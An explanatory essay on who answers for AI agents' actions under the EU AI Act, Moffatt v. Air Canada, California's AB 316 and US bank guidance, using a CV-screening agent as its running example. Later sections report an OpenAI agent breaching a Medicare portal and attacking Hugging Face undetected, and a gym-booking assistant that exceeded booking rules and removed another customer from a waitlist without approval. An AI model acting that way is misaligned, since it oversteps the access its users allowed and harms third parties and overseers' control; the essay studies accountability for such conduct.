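Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), organising CVs, confirming licences and scheduling interviews can all be exempt, because they don't materially affect who gets the job. Scoring and ranking applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The Commission treats an agent that does all of these tasks as a single high-risk system, so a provider can't avoid the rules by dividing it into modules, and having a person approve the results doesn't exempt it either. The guidelines aren't law, and Secure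 Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

The employer is normally the deployer, but it can become the provider by accident. According to the articles in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a company becomes the provider when it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A recruiter might do this by telling a general office assistant to rank a folder of CVs. The employer would then take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assistant's original maker would have to help with this, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

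### What the log has to contain

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified each match. It has no such list for recruitment systems, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

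*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough for work that people and AI do together. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. For example, a log may contain an applicant's score and a recruiter's approval without showing whether the recruiter opened the CV. The software could record that too, along with the time spent on each page, but this data would also show how the recruiter works. An employer that used an AI system to evaluate recruiters from it would probably be running a second high-risk system.

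The provider must keep the logs it controls (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*), and so must the deployer (European Commission, *Article 26*). The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If an employer keeps its logs for only six months, an applicant rejected in January who learns in September that the agent had been misreading foreign degrees may find that the evidence is gone. An employer whose agent runs on the provider's servers may never have had the logs, so it should secure access to them in the contract.

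*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies a more basic obstacle, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This conclusion concerns only untraceable drift, and a provider can trace a good deal of drift by recording the version of the model and instructions behind every score and rerunning an evaluation suite after each change, unless the company serving the model replaces it without notice, as Together AI did.

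### Software's share and a person's share

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For the screening agent, the work divides roughly like this:

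| Duty | What software can supply | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Record events | Log scores, tool calls and versions | Decide which events would reveal an unfair rejection |
| Notice faults | Raise an alarm when rejection rates shift | Find the cause and decide whether it is a risk |
| Override | Show the CV next to the score | Read the CV and change the decision |
| Stop | Halt the agent in a safe state | Use the authority to halt it |
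| Inform applicants | Send each applicant a notice | Answer their questions |
| Report incidents | Collect the relevant logs | Tell the provider and the authorities |

Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for police and border control. It doesn't require a person to approve every rejection, but the EU's data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

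If the recruiter reads only the 20 applications that the agent selected, nobody sees its mistakes among the rejected ones. Suppose the agent wrongly rejected 5% of the 580, or 29 people. At five minutes each, reading every rejected application would take about 48 hours. A random sample of 60 would take five hours and have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 29. The sample would probably reveal the fault, but it would include only about three of the 29, so somebody would have to read the other rejected applications to find the rest.

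The employer should decide in advance what would lead to that rereading. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It says they should name a reviewer and specify which decisions that person can make, what triggers an intervention and how to escalate a problem. For the screening agent, two wrong rejections in the sample might be the trigger, and the named recruiter would need the authority to suspend the agent without asking the manager who bought it.

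### Air Canada's chatbot

An employer could fulfil all these duties and still harm an applicant, who would then want compensation. A Canadian small-claims case involved one possible defence, that a company isn't responsible for what its software tells customers.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the discount.

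In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, which covered a fare difference of $650.88 plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

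Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a "separate legal entity". The phrase is Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline never explained, but news reports have since attributed it to Air Canada. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes one of these reports.

Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so the case doesn't establish that a company must pay for every false answer. An airline with good test results could try to show that it had been careful. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and the main evidence of the conversation was a screenshot from Moffatt, the passenger. A company that kept a trace could at least check whether such a screenshot was complete.

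The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned an incorrect answer rather than an action. It doesn't settle, for example, whether an airline could reclaim a refund its agent paid by mistake.

### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars one version of this defence. In a civil case, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

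The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully and cited Air Canada's attempt, so the law's immediate effect may be small. Supporters wanted to settle the question before companies spent years testing it in court. The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet feared that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about an AI system. The enacted text reduces this risk because it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

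If an agent sends a customer's refund to the wrong person, the customer still has to prove their case. The shop might blame the agent's developer, and the developer might reply that the shop switched off an identity check. AB 316 doesn't settle which of them is liable, but it prevents both from blaming the agent's autonomy.

Test results could help either side. If the shop's evaluation suite had revealed misdirected refunds and the shop released the agent anyway, it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A shop that ran no tests would have no record of ignoring a known fault, but a court could ask whether a careful shop would have run them. Insurance may not cover the loss. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies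 still have significant gaps.

### American banks and SR 26-2

American bank supervisors have so far left AI agents out of their guidance on managing models, such as those that estimate credit risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with SR 26-2. American Banker quotes its statement that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore outside its scope. *SR 26-2 lands*, by the software vendor Roval AI, reports that this statement is in a footnote and quotes the next sentence, which leaves a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

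The exclusion has limited effect because the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they will criticize a bank when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank whose agent kept paying the wrong accounts would probably not avoid criticism by citing the exclusion. KPMG adds that the agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, so they may still write guidance for it.

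### The Medicare portal: detection, reporting and responsibility

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

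A long delay between an agent's action and the company's notification can have two causes. The company may have taken three months to discover what its agent did, in which case it needs better monitoring. Or it may have discovered the breach within days and told nobody, in which case the monitoring worked and better telemetry would not have helped. Incident reports should therefore give the date of discovery as well as the dates of the action and the notification.

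Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said that OpenAI failed to detect its agent's days-long attack on Hugging Face in July until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted.

Article 26 would require the deployer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately, but only once the deployer has identified one. A company with poor monitoring would identify and report fewer incidents, although failing to monitor would itself breach the article. The rule might not cover a case like the Medicare breach, because an agent doesn't become high-risk just by ending up somewhere its provider never intended.

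After an incident is reported, someone still has to answer for it by explaining why the agent could reach the portal, paying for the investigation and dealing with any patients affected. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* examines how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply to such cases. Criminal law is likely to fit poorly, since it often depends on what a person intended, and perhaps nobody intended the agent to break in. That doesn't free the company of responsibility. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) to the Hugging Face attack, one expert insisted that "The AI went rogue" must not be used to shift responsibility away from the institutions involved.

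### The dispute about human sign-off

A common answer is to have a person approve every consequential decision. A rejected applicant can then ask the reviewer for reasons, and the reviewer may notice a circumstance that no rule covers. The reviewer also has a reason to be careful, because they could be blamed for a mistake.

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failures despite having little control over it. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and a reviewer who takes the blame can similarly protect the company behind the system. For example, a recruiter who has an hour to approve 580 rejections gets about six seconds for each. If one of the applicants sues, the log will contain the recruiter's name and the time of approval.

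Human review can work, but how well depends on the reviewer's time, information and reasons to care. Doctronic's physicians questioned some renewals, although Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* therefore goes too far in its broader objection that there is no evidence that human oversight works.

Defenders of sign-off can therefore reply that the remedy is better review. The AI Act partly supports this by requiring overseers to have competence, authority and support. But Articles 14 and 26 set no maximum workload, and being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. An employer could measure the problem by adding to the recruiter's queue some applications that the agent wrongly rejected in tests. If the recruiter approved most of those rejections, the employer should stop counting the signature as a check.

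Another reply is to hold responsible whoever sets the agent's permissions, in the example the manager who let the agent reject people before anyone had read their applications. The manager made that decision once, with time to study the test results, and can reverse it. This seems much fairer than blaming the recruiter. The AI Act already holds a company responsible in a similar way when it gives a system a new, high-risk purpose, but it doesn't extend this to permissions in general.

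It is not always clear who set an agent's permissions. The provider may have chosen the defaults, the IT department may have connected the agent to the company's email, and a manager may have switched on automatic rejections. Unless the company records who approved each step, each can blame the others.

Sometimes the person who sets the permissions is a customer with no more control than the recruiter. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user had asked for a booking but hadn't explicitly approved either step, and the gym's system had accepted both. If the user had to answer for everything, a customer would become the crumple zone instead of an employee. The assistant's developer and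 the gym were better able to prevent what happened.

Holding the manager responsible also doesn't give a rejected applicant a second decision. The employer needs someone with the authority to reverse the agent's decision. If 20 of the 580 asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take five hours in total. But people appeal only if they suspect a mistake. Article 26 requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but not whether the system misread their CV, so the employer would still need to check a random sample of the rejections.

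The company can also pay for the harm without making the reviewer a scapegoat. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt, and the tribunal didn't ask which employee had approved the chatbot's answers. Neither compensation alone nor a name on the record, such as that of the nominal prescriber in Utah's trial, ensures that anyone looks at the case. If the employer pays for wrongful rejections, the recruiter's job can be to explain and correct them. The employer might still dismiss the recruiter, but a log of the 580 approvals and the single hour allowed for them would be good evidence that whoever set the workload was at fault.
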